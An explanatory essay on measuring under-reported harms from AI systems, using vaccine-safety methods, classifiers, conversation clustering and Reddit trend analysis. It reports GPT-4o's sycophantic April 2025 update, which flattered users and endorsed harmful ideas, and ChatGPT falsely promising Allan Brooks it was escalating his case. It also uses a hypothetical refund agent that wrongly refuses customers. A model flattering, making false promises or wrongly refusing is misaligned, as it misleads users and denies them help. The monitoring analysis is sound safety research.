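A neighbourhood may have few reports of fallen trees because few trees fall there or because residents rarely report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that a list of incidents and the times of their first reports is not enough to distinguish these two explanations. They solve the problem by using duplicates, which are further reports about the same incident.

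The first report establishes that the tree has fallen. From then on, the researchers count further reports until the city inspects the tree or a fixed period ends. They assume that residents report independently of each other and at a constant average rate. The rate after the first report is then the same as the rate before it, and one can estimate it as

reports per day = total further reports / total days of counting

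where both totals cover all incidents of the same kind. The average delay before the first report is one divided by this rate.

Suppose residents of a neighbourhood report 100 fallen branches, and the city counts further reports on each branch for ten days, or 1,000 branch-days in total. If 200 further reports arrive, the rate is 0.2 per branch per day, so the first report comes an average of five days after a branch falls. In a second neighbourhood with 100 reported branches but only 50 further reports, the average delay is 20 days. The city can calculate these delays without knowing how many branches fell in either neighbourhood.

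Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to over 100,000 reports about New York's street trees and over 900,000 reports to Chicago's transport and water departments. They estimated the following average delays for New York:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Damage to roots, sewers or pavements | 111 days | 221 days |

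Reporting rates differed threefold between some smaller areas of the two boroughs. In New York, richer, whiter and better-educated areas reported faster, even after the researchers accounted for the type and severity of the problem. Some of these patterns differed in Chicago. Comparing areas by reported incidents per tree would have been misleading, because the areas that reported fastest had, if anything, slightly fewer.

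The gap between the boroughs is about twofold in every row only because the model applies the same borough effect to every problem. The table therefore isn't evidence for the assumption behind the reporting odds ratio, that a group is equally reluctant to report every kind of harm. The comparison between boroughs is probably more reliable than the exact number of days, because far more trees received no second report than the simple model predicts, and the researchers had to correct for this.

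The refund company could hardly use this method for refusals, because usually only one customer knows about a refusal, whereas many people walk past a fallen tree. Liu and colleagues note that their method does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat. The company could apply it to faults that many customers encounter independently, such as a broken web page, but a group that readily reports broken pages may be reluctant to dispute a refusal.

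### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Public complaints can work very fast. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

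The tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update. It did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

Users soon complained on social media that the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, according to Dai and colleagues. Some users posted examples from their own work, while others made up absurd prompts to show how readily it would agree. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday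 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Within days of the release, OpenAI found and reversed a fault that its tests had missed. Dai and colleagues consider the public complaints essential to this response. OpenAI's account mentions user feedback and other internal signals but does not separate their influence, so it is hard to know how quickly the company would have acted without the complaints.

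### Harms that do not spread online

Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged "spiritual delusions". Many cases had been developing for weeks, so the April update could not be the whole explanation. Major publications covered the cases, but no comparably quick fix followed. Dai and colleagues write that OpenAI published no blog post explicitly addressing the problem, although the company later estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

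They say one obvious reason for the difference is that OpenAI could fix the sudden rise in sycophancy by restoring an old model, while the delusions seemed to arise from long use. They also suspect that the two platforms mattered. Likes and reposts on X (formerly Twitter) gave a crude count of how many people had the same problem, while Reddit threads and magazine features were individual stories, which are easier to dismiss as exceptions.

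More broadly, they argue that public complaints reveal harms that are common and easy to share. Sycophancy affected nearly everyone, and users could demonstrate it with a single funny or alarming screenshot. A fault that affects a small group may be hard to show to others. If a second-language writer posted a wrongful refusal from the refund agent, most readers who tried the same request in fluent prose would get the right answer and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

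The two episodes differ in too many ways to show how much virality matters. But the argument seems right for small groups, and it is the main reason Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting". People affected by a particular AI system would report their experiences to an organisation, which would combine the reports over time and act when they showed a pattern. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, usually deal with one fault at a time instead.

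The choice of organisation involves a trade-off. A developer can investigate quickly and restore an earlier version of the product, but it can also ignore or conceal what it finds. An outside group can apply public or legal pressure, but it has less data and may run out of money. A business customer, such as a hospital that uses an AI scribe, falls in between. It can change how its own staff use the product and press the developer to fix it.

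### RegretsReporter and FairFare

For Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. About 4% of them sent any reports, for a total of 3,362. The extension also recorded how many videos each volunteer watched, including volunteers who reported nothing, which provided a denominator for calculating reporting rates.

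Mozilla's volunteers reported 17.5 YouTube regrets per 10,000 videos in countries where English is not the main language, compared with 11.0 in English-speaking countries. Mozilla concluded that YouTube served non-English speakers worse. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it could arise if volunteers in the non-English-speaking countries reported 1.6 times as readily. Mozilla acknowledges this kind of bias and mentions cultural differences in reporting as a possible explanation. It also classified countries by their main language, so it did not know which language each volunteer spoke.

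Research assistants checked about a third of the reports and judged that 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's own rules or should not have been recommended. Of these videos, 36% of the non-English ones concerned the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with 14% of the English ones. This comparison is less sensitive to a group's general readiness to report, for the same reason that the reporting odds ratio is. Mozilla excluded two volunteers who had sent 231 and 109 reports, as nobody else had sent more than 65.

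FairFare uses pay records instead of people's impressions to measure how much of each fare Uber keeps. Researchers built it with a Colorado union in 2023. Drivers connected their Uber accounts, which gave the researchers their pay history, including rides nobody would have complained about (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025). Across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, Uber kept an average of 30%. This figure is somewhat too high because the researchers removed rides on which Uber had lost money.

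In a survey, participating drivers estimated that Uber kept 55% of their fares, but their records showed that it kept 33%. That was still more than the 21% they considered fair, so they had a grievance, but a database of their complaints would have greatly exaggerated the harm. Union organisers told the researchers that the findings helped them draft and argue for a Colorado law, signed in June 2024, that requires companies to disclose how they split each fare.

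FairFare's data still depended on which drivers joined. The union recruited its own members, and some drivers were wary of signing up. The sample of 45 drivers was also too small to compare groups reliably. Customers of the refund agent could similarly donate their full history of requests and decisions to a consumer organisation, whose staff could then find wrongful refusals that the customers had not recognised.

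### Remedies for silence

The simplest remedy is to put a report button next to every refusal, in the customer's own language. This might help a good deal, since patients most often stayed silent because they did not know about reporting. The button would also change reporting rates immediately, so the company should not compare reports from before and after its introduction without accounting for that change.

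A company can also ask a random sample of customers about harms instead of waiting for them to complain. Drug safety researchers do something similar to measure under-reporting. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared the rate of spontaneous side effect reports for two eye medicines with the rate found in an active surveillance study, both per 10,000 daily doses. Comparing complaints with the sample's answers separately for each group of customers would show which groups stay silent.

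If the refund company asked customers whether the agent had wrongly refused them, it would need about 7,700 answers each from second-language writers and other customers, similar to the numbers in the A/B test. If one customer in five replied, it would have to ask 38,500 in each group. Some customers will also wrongly believe that the company owed them money. If they make up another 5% of each group, the company would need about 37,000 answers per group. Asking customers therefore works much better if staff check the answers. Even then, it can't reveal refusals that customers don't recognise as wrong.

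Staff can also verify a random sample of the reports that customers send without prompting. This shows how many reports are false but doesn't measure how many harmed customers never reported. To measure that, staff would have to look up which wrongly refused customers had complained, which takes far more work. Even with 1,000 wrongful refusals from each group, staff would expect only about 16 complaints from second-language writers and 27 from others. Second-language writers' readiness to report, relative to others, would then be 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 1.10. Finding those 1,000 cases among second-language writers would mean checking a random sample of about 67,000 of them. That check would already measure the harm directly, so the company would hardly need the reports.

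If analysts can't measure the reporting bias, they can assume a limit b on how much more readily than average any group reports, and divide the group's excess by b, as in the β / b bound. The New York figures suggest caution in choosing that limit. If a group might report twice as readily as average, it must send more than twice its expected share of reports before the company can conclude that it suffers any excess harm. Mozilla's ratio of 1.6 would not be enough. A high limit prevents false alarms about groups that report readily, but it doesn't help analysts find harm to groups that seldom report.

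Relatives and professionals can report when the harmed person can't or won't. This is especially important for delusions, since people who have them usually don't see them as a problem. Dai and colleagues suggest accepting reports from friends and family, for example from someone whose partner a chatbot has been calling a "chosen one" for two weeks. For the refund agent, reports could come from consumer advisers or from staff who answer the phone.

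In drug safety, by contrast, only health professionals could report at first, and patients still sent only 9% of reports in 2014, according to Costa and colleagues. European rules that took effect in 2012 encouraged patients to report directly. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the later growth in European reports mainly to non-serious reports from people outside the health professions. Opening a system to more people may therefore bring in many non-serious reports along with the serious ones. Reports from relatives also introduce a bias, because people who live alone have fewer relatives around to notice a problem.

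## Conversation logs and public posts

People who never send a harm report may still describe the harm to the agent. In May 2025 Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversations with ChatGPT that convinced him the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised it had misled him, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately, and it answered that it was escalating the conversation for review. Adler (2025) analysed the million-word transcript with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and called such answers false promises. He also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

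OpenAI could have found such conversations in its logs, but at the time it was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### From messages to a rate per user

To estimate how common a problem is, a developer first writes down what counts as a case. The developer then runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on all conversations or a random sample. Trained staff read some of the conversations it flagged and some it did not, to see how often it is wrong. Finally, the developer counts people rather than messages, so someone who writes forty messages about suicide in a week counts once.

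OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of this kind:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

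The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work* in February 2026. If the percentages had stayed the same, that would be about 630,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning. A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly figure would also be 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%.

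Counting per user can also make a group seem to have more problems simply because its members use the agent more. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. Someone who sends 10 messages a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag that week, and someone who sends 50 has about a 5% chance.

A sign of distress in a conversation is not evidence that the agent caused it. People who are already ill may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, and the 0.07% figure is compatible with ChatGPT causing many of these episodes, causing none, or preventing some. To learn more, a developer would need a comparison, such as an A/B test, or records of what happened to users outside the product.

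Logs are better evidence about the agent's own replies. OpenAI estimated that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines in difficult conversations about mental health. But it did not publish the rate before or after the update, so outsiders can't work out how many users got a bad reply. It also gave no breakdown by language, age or any other trait, so the estimate would not show whether the update made replies worse for a particular group.

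OpenAI's newer figures mostly concern replies or time spent. In 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses in tests had improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases, but this does not measure how common such cases are. In October it published figures on one group, teenagers, who spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. Fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average is weak evidence of safety if harm is concentrated among those heavy users.

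### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Signs absent | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |
| All users | 10,623 | 989,377 | 1,000,000 |

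Only 630 of the 10,623 alarms, or about 6%, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.94%. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) makes the same kind of projection for three filters meant to detect messages from people in crisis, because a filter that does well on a test set full of such messages may raise mostly false alarms in ordinary traffic.

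A developer who reported the share of flagged users would get 1.06%, fifteen times the true rate. If the classifier's error rates are known, a standard formula corrects this:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.010623 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.07%

For rare events, however, the formula is extremely sensitive to the specificity. If the developer assumed 99% but the real figure was 98.9%, the estimate would be 0.18%. If the real figure was 99.1%, the estimate would be −0.04%, which is impossible. OpenAI similarly warns that small differences in measurement can change its percentages significantly, that its estimates may change materially, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. A rise from 0.07% to 0.10% in a later publication could therefore be due entirely to a change in OpenAI's classifier.

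Having people check the alarms is safer. A random 1,000 of the flagged users would include about 59 real cases, which would put the rate of detected cases between roughly 0.05% and 0.08%. But if reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the false alarms, the estimate would include 500 false cases on top of the 630 real ones. Even experts often disagree about such conversations. When clinicians judged for OpenAI whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

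Missed cases are harder to count. At 70 missed cases per million users, staff who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users would find fewer than one on average. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which covers 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, describes two ways to look for missed cases. In one batch, a language model acted as a second detector and checked the conversations four times. Psychologists then read every conversation that the model had flagged at least once and the classifier had not flagged. This method reduces the reading needed to find missed cases, but it cannot find cases that both detectors miss.

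Clinicians also read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing what either detector had decided. They looked for failures, meaning conversations where a user mentioned suicide or self-harm and received no crisis resources. If reviewers find no failures in n conversations, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"), since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one. For 600 conversations the limit is 0.5%, about seven times OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania. Lowering the limit to 0.07% would take about 4,300 conversations without a failure.

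Outsiders can create test conversations even though they can't read a company's logs. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account. OpenAI had promised to notify parents of dangerous conversations, but no alerts arrived. By the rule of three, no alerts on 12 accounts would mean that fewer than about a quarter of such accounts produce one.

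OpenAI replied that linking the accounts can take hours and that most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts were active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered an alert. The test doesn't show how well OpenAI's classifier works, because the classifier may have flagged conversations for which the company sent no alert.

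### How a classifier hides or invents a group difference

Classifiers often work less well in some languages than in others. Suppose the company in the refund example uses a classifier to find wrongful refusals in its logs. The table shows two ways the classifier could mislead the company about second-language writers.

| | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
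| Everyone else | 1.0% | 90% | 99% | 1.89% |
| Second-language writers after the update, with more missed cases | 1.5% | 60% | 99% | 1.89% |
| Second-language writers before the update, with more false alarms | 1.0% | 90% | 98% | 2.88% |

In the second row, the classifier misses so many cases in the group that the figures no longer show the harm. In the third row, the group seems to have about 50% more wrongful refusals, although its true rate is the same as everyone else's.

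Checking only the flagged customers would expose the false difference but not the hidden harm. With more false alarms, staff would confirm 31% of the flags on second-language writers and 48% of the others. With more missed cases, they would confirm 48% in both groups and might conclude that the classifier works equally well for everyone. The company therefore needs a labelled sample from each group, in which staff check a random selection of flagged and unflagged customers. It can then calculate

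rate in the group = F × c + (1 − F) × m

where F is the share of the group that the classifier flags, c is the share of flagged customers whom staff confirm as wrongly refused, and m is the share of unflagged customers whom staff find to have been wrongly refused. For second-language writers in the second row, this gives

0.0189 × 0.48 + 0.9811 × 0.0061 = 1.5%

and for everyone else

0.0189 × 0.48 + 0.9811 × 0.0010 = 1.0%

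To detect this difference with 80% power, staff would have to check about 500 flagged and 2,400 unflagged customers in each group, compared with about 7,700 in each group without the classifier. The classifier is therefore worth using, but a company that relies on it without these checks gets the wrong answer however many conversations it processes. For a problem as rare as psychosis, the unflagged sample would have to be far larger, so a developer can probably correct the estimate only for its largest groups.

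Comparing the group with its own past takes less work. If the classifier had also missed 40% of the group's cases before the update, it would have flagged 1.59% of second-language writers in the month before and 1.89% in the month after. The measured rise would be 19% instead of the true 50%, but with 100,000 group members it would still be far too large to be chance. The comparison fails if the update changes how the agent words refusals, making them easier or harder for the classifier to recognise.

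Language models can also look for problems that nobody has defined in advance. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI judges that review millions of conversations in several languages, quote the evidence and explain the likely effect on the user. Users apparently could not perceive some of the problems the judges found. A judge that works better in one language than another would still distort comparisons between groups, so it needs the same labelled samples.

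### The people who read conversations

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rating the replies. Leaked documents showed that they were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, among other things. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. One person who works with the conversations doubted that users knew people were reading them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that in Europe, companies that collect such data must inform users.

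OpenAI has also said that when it detects users planning to harm others, a small trained team reviews the conversations and can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to sort through millions of messages and could not keep up with the disturbing ones.

This is unsurprising, since the imaginary classifier above would flag about 9.6 million of 900 million users every week. If one reviewer could check 1,000 users a week, OpenAI would need 9,600 reviewers to check everyone it flagged. Estimating a rate takes only a few thousand randomly chosen conversations, so a company can know fairly well how common a problem is and still fail to reach most of the people who have it. The contractors' ratings could help measure harm, but only if OpenAI chose the conversations at random or recorded how it chose them,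 and also recorded each user's group.

### Clustering conversations without reading them

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system for studying conversations with Claude while showing analysts as little private information as possible. A language model first summarises each conversation by answering a question about it, such as what the topic is or how the user writes prompts. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for summaries with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k clusters. It places k centres among the embeddings, then repeatedly assigns each summary to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its summaries' embeddings, until little changes. Analysts see only clusters that include a minimum number of different users, not the conversations themselves.

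If the refund company recorded the language of each conversation, it could compare how often each group appears in each cluster. It might find that 2% of second-language writers end up in a cluster of people who repeat a request after a refusal, compared with 1% of other customers. It could calculate these rates because it would know the total number of customers in each group. The difference would be a signal about a problem nobody had thought to define, but it would not show that the refusals were wrong.

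The privacy protections can hide small groups. If a cluster needs at least 100 users and only 40 speakers of a minority language have the same problem, their cluster disappears or merges with a larger one. A summary may also leave out what caused the harm. Once a model has rewritten a confused exchange as "customer requests refund for late parcel", an analyst can't see that the agent misread the customer's grammar. The company could reduce this problem by asking the summarising model whether the agent seemed to misunderstand the user.

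Summaries of conversation clusters can leak private information even after details are removed, and *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for such leaks. *Urania* (2025) goes further than Clio by offering differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output. In the simplest form of differential privacy, adding or removing that data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Urania achieves this partly by describing clusters only with keywords that many conversations share. This excludes rare keywords, so the summaries probably miss some harms that affect few people.

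### Three years of r/ChatGPT

Outsiders usually have to rely on what users say in public. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai and colleagues collected 137,154 posts that 89,346 people wrote on the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit between December 2022 and November 2025. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text with a few features from a larger set, so they did not have to decide in advance what to look for. It found 128 features and used up to four for each post. A language model named each feature, for example "emotional support or therapy", and labelled the posts.

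They then tested whether trends had changed at any of twelve major OpenAI releases. For each feature, they fitted a line that can bend only on release dates:

share of posts on day t = a + Σ γⱼ × max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here τⱼ is the date of release j and γⱼ is the change in slope after it. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept the slope changes that appeared in at least half. Posts about therapy and posts about attachment to ChatGPT both began to rise at the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Few people posted about both, so the two trends were largely separate.

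The date is imprecise because the line can bend only at a release, so the method would also assign a change that began in early June to a nearby release. OpenAI was adding other features around that time too, including a memory feature in April and a new voice mode in July. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, but they find it striking that the trends in so many emotional topics changed in the same few months.

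They replayed the posts day by day with a method called PuLSE to see whether anyone could have noticed at the time. PuLSE uses sequential tests to check whether a feature has become more than 5% more common since monitoring began, and it learns new features when the old ones no longer describe the posts well. The test for therapy raised its first alarm on 29 October 2024, five and a half months after GPT-4o's release but about six months before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew.

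Dai and colleagues already knew that therapy mattered when they chose it as the feature to test. With the features learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, the test never raised an alarm. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have raised one at about the same time as therapy, but they doubt that anyone would have thought it important. An alarm also shows only that a topic is growing. People who posted about therapy were about eleven times as likely as others to describe how ChatGPT had helped them, so the growth could reflect benefit as well as harm.

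Posts also can't show how common something is. A topic's share of posts may rise because people have stopped posting about other things, and posts about basic use of ChatGPT did decline. Reddit users are more often young, male, white and educated than the general population, and someone who struggles to write in English is unlikely to complain on an English-language forum. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints involved emotional engagement, although an earlier study of ChatGPT's logs had put such use at about 1.9% of messages. Dai and colleagues see this difference as some evidence of how much these users were affected. But as with harm reports, the difference could also arise because people who have lost a companion are more inclined to post than people who have lost help with spreadsheets.

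### When an AI companion changes

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 events from 19 platforms, including the loss of GPT-4o, in which a company changed or shut down an AI that users had an ongoing relationship with. Some of these changes were safety measures. For example, Character.AI barred people under 18 from open-ended chats in late 2025, after a 14-year-old user's suicide and the legal pressure that followed. Some users found the loss very distressing.

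The researchers used software to measure expressions of distress in Reddit posts and comments before and after each event. Using an interrupted time series, they compared what people wrote after the event with a prediction of how the forum would have continued without it. They used data from other forums to help remove changes that affected Reddit as a whole. Across the events, expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately. Several forms of distress rose more when the event removed or severely restricted the features that had sustained the relationship.

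This is stronger evidence of an effect than the bend at GPT-4o's release, because it combines many events on known dates and includes a comparison with other forums. However, Do and colleagues included most kinds of event only if there was a documented negative reaction from users, so their average overstates the effect of a typical product change. They also measured whole communities, where expressions of distress can rise because the same people feel worse, or because distressed people who seldom post start posting while contented users stay away. Either way, the measure leaves out users who lost a companion and never wrote about it, some of whom may have been the worst affected.

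## Outcome and business metrics: scanning many groups over time

Routine records may capture harms that people never report or write about. A hospital records a stroke even if the patient doesn't suspect a vaccine, and a bank records a disputed payment even if the customer doesn't blame an AI agent. Active surveillance uses such records on everyone exposed, so analysts can calculate how often a harm occurs, which they can't do from harm reports or public posts alone. They can also split the records into as many groups as they like, but this creates other problems.

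### The Vaccine Safety Datalink and Sentinel

The CDC started the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with four health care organisations. It now covers 13 organisations and more than 15.5 million people a year, according to *Vaccine safety signal detection and evaluation* (Su, 2025). A study number links each person's vaccinations to their later diagnoses in clinics, emergency departments and hospitals.

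The Datalink's researchers began checking new vaccines every week after the failure of Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus. More than 500,000 American infants had received it before studies showed that it greatly increased the risk of intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes how the researchers replayed old records week by week and found they could have detected the problem fairly easily. Weekly monitoring became routine in 2005.

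It soon found a real harm from a new vaccine that combined the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with the chickenpox vaccine. Children who got the combined vaccine had about twice the risk of a seizure, almost always with fever, as children who got the two vaccines as separate injections (a ratio of 1.98, with a 95% interval of 1.43 to 2.73). After further analyses confirmed this, the CDC recommended separate injections for first doses given between 12 and 47 months of age, unless the parents preferred the combined vaccine.

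A later signal concerned a single age group and was probably false. In January 2023 the CDC and the FDA announced a possible increase in ischemic strokes (those caused by a blocked blood vessel) among people aged 65 and over who had received Pfizer's updated Covid-19 booster. The weekly analysis compared people vaccinated in the past 21 days with similar people vaccinated 43 to 63 days earlier. The excess shrank as data accumulated, and by April the ratio between the two groups was 1.26, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.60.

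Datalink researchers then ran a slower analysis that compared different periods in the same person's life. It showed no significant increase, but the ratio for older people who had a flu vaccine on the same day was 1.25 (0.94 to 1.68), so a small effect was still possible. The following year, an FDA study of 7.6 million older people who received that season's Covid-19 vaccines found a ratio of 1.03 for Pfizer's vaccine.

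False signals have been common. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviews three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. Nine of the ten signals were spurious. If each of these 25 to 35 combinations had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect only one or two false signals. Yih and colleagues also blame poor estimates of background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups. Correcting for the number of tests can't remove these errors, so someone has to investigate each signal. Yet two-thirds of the 18 studies of such monitoring reviewed in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reported no rigorous follow-up.

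The FDA's Sentinel system is much larger, which helps with rare harms. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) used an early version of Sentinel to study RotaTeq, a successor to Rotashield. It found about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 first doses, or roughly eight among the 507,874 first doses in the study. The FDA added the result to the product information. Studies in other countries had already found this risk, and Sentinel measured its size in American infants.

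Sentinel has also helped establish a harm to children. The FDA had noticed a published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025), the agency used Sentinel to see how many children took these drugs and how often their blood sugar fell too low. The results, together with other evidence, led to a warning about the risk to children and to anyone who can't communicate the symptoms.

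But neither system routinely looks at many groups. Davis explains that the weekly Datalink files held only five to ten variables, with counts by age and sex. He says the team resisted requests for breakdowns by ethnicity or other illnesses because these would have slowed the work. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of American children, left out race and ethnicity because the records often lacked them. A company that runs an AI agent can usually split its data by hundreds of traits with almost no extra effort.

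### Testing a count against an expected count

The Datalink's standard test is the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It compares c, the number of events so far, with μ, the number expected if the product does no harm:

score = c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The score is 0 if there are no more events than expected. Suppose staff at the refund company check the requests of 2,000 randomly chosen second-language writers in the month after the update. At the old rate of 1.0%, they would expect 20 wrongful refusals, but they find 32:

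score = 32 × ln(32/20) − (32 − 20) = 15.04 − 12 = 3.04

The score is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If wrongful refusals have become 1.6 times as common, a count of 32 is about 21 times (e^3.04) as probable as it would be if nothing had changed. The test is called "maximized" because it uses the increase that fits the data best, here 32/20 = 1.6.

The Datalink first used an older test, which required analysts to choose in advance the size of the increase to test for. For a chosen ratio r, the score was c ln r − (r − 1)μ. If 24 events occur when 20 are expected, the score is +0.4 for r = 1.2 and −3.4 for r = 2. The same data would therefore give slight evidence of harm to an analyst who chose 1.2 and strong evidence against it to one who chose 2. Davis says that this problem led the statistician Martin Kulldorff to develop MaxSPRT.

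Whether 3.04 is high enough for an alarm depends on how long the company plans to keep monitoring, because a high score is more likely to occur by chance over a longer period. In *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, Kulldorff and Silva (2015) express the planned length as the number of expected events at which monitoring stops. The betting test for harm reports, by contrast, does not need a planned end.

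The score can cross a threshold only when an event occurs, so for each successive event, one can calculate how early it would have to occur to push the score over the threshold, and how likely this is if the product is harmless. Kulldorff and Silva add up these probabilities and adjust the threshold until the total is 5%. If monitoring stops at 20 expected events, the threshold is 3.63, so a score of 3.04 does not raise an alarm. An alarm would take 34 wrongful refusals, whereas an ordinary one-sided test done only once would need 29.

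If the company requires at least six events before any alarm, the threshold falls from 3.63 to 3.00 and the 32 wrongful refusals become a signal. With the higher threshold, even one event raises an alarm if it arrives before 0.01 events are expected. This has a 1% chance of happening to a harmless product, so it uses up a fifth of the permitted false alarms on evidence that nobody would find convincing. The company has to choose the minimum before seeing the data. Kulldorff and Silva consider three to six events reasonable.

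The planned length matters more. The table shows the standard test with no minimum number of events, when the true increase is 50%. The times assume staff check 2,000 second-language writers every month.

| Monitoring stops at | Threshold | Chance of detecting the harm | Average time to an alarm, if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 expected events (1 month) | 3.63 | 45% | under 2 weeks |
| 50 expected events (2.5 months) | 3.82 | 80% | 1 month |
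| 100 expected events (5 months) | 3.95 | 98% | 1.5 months |

Planning for five months of monitoring raises the threshold only slightly and makes detection almost certain. In drug safety, extending the monitoring takes few extra resources once the system exists. But if a company updates its agent weekly, longer monitoring again mixes data from several versions.

MaxSPRT also assumes that the expected number is known exactly. If the old rate of wrongful refusals had really been 1.1%, staff should have expected 22, and the score would be 1.99 instead of 3.04. So an error of one-tenth in the background rate can matter more than the choice of threshold.

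### Scanning a tree of harms and groups

To use MaxSPRT, analysts must choose a harm and a group in advance. The tree-based scan statistic, also developed by Kulldorff and usually called TreeScan after its software, searches many such combinations at once. Analysts arrange the possible harms in a hierarchy, from broad categories down to specific ones. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of paralytic ileus (a bowel that has stopped moving), which is a single leaf on the tree, while "diseases of the digestive system" is one of the largest branches. A drug that causes many related problems may produce too few cases of each to stand out, but still produce a clear excess on the branch that contains them all.

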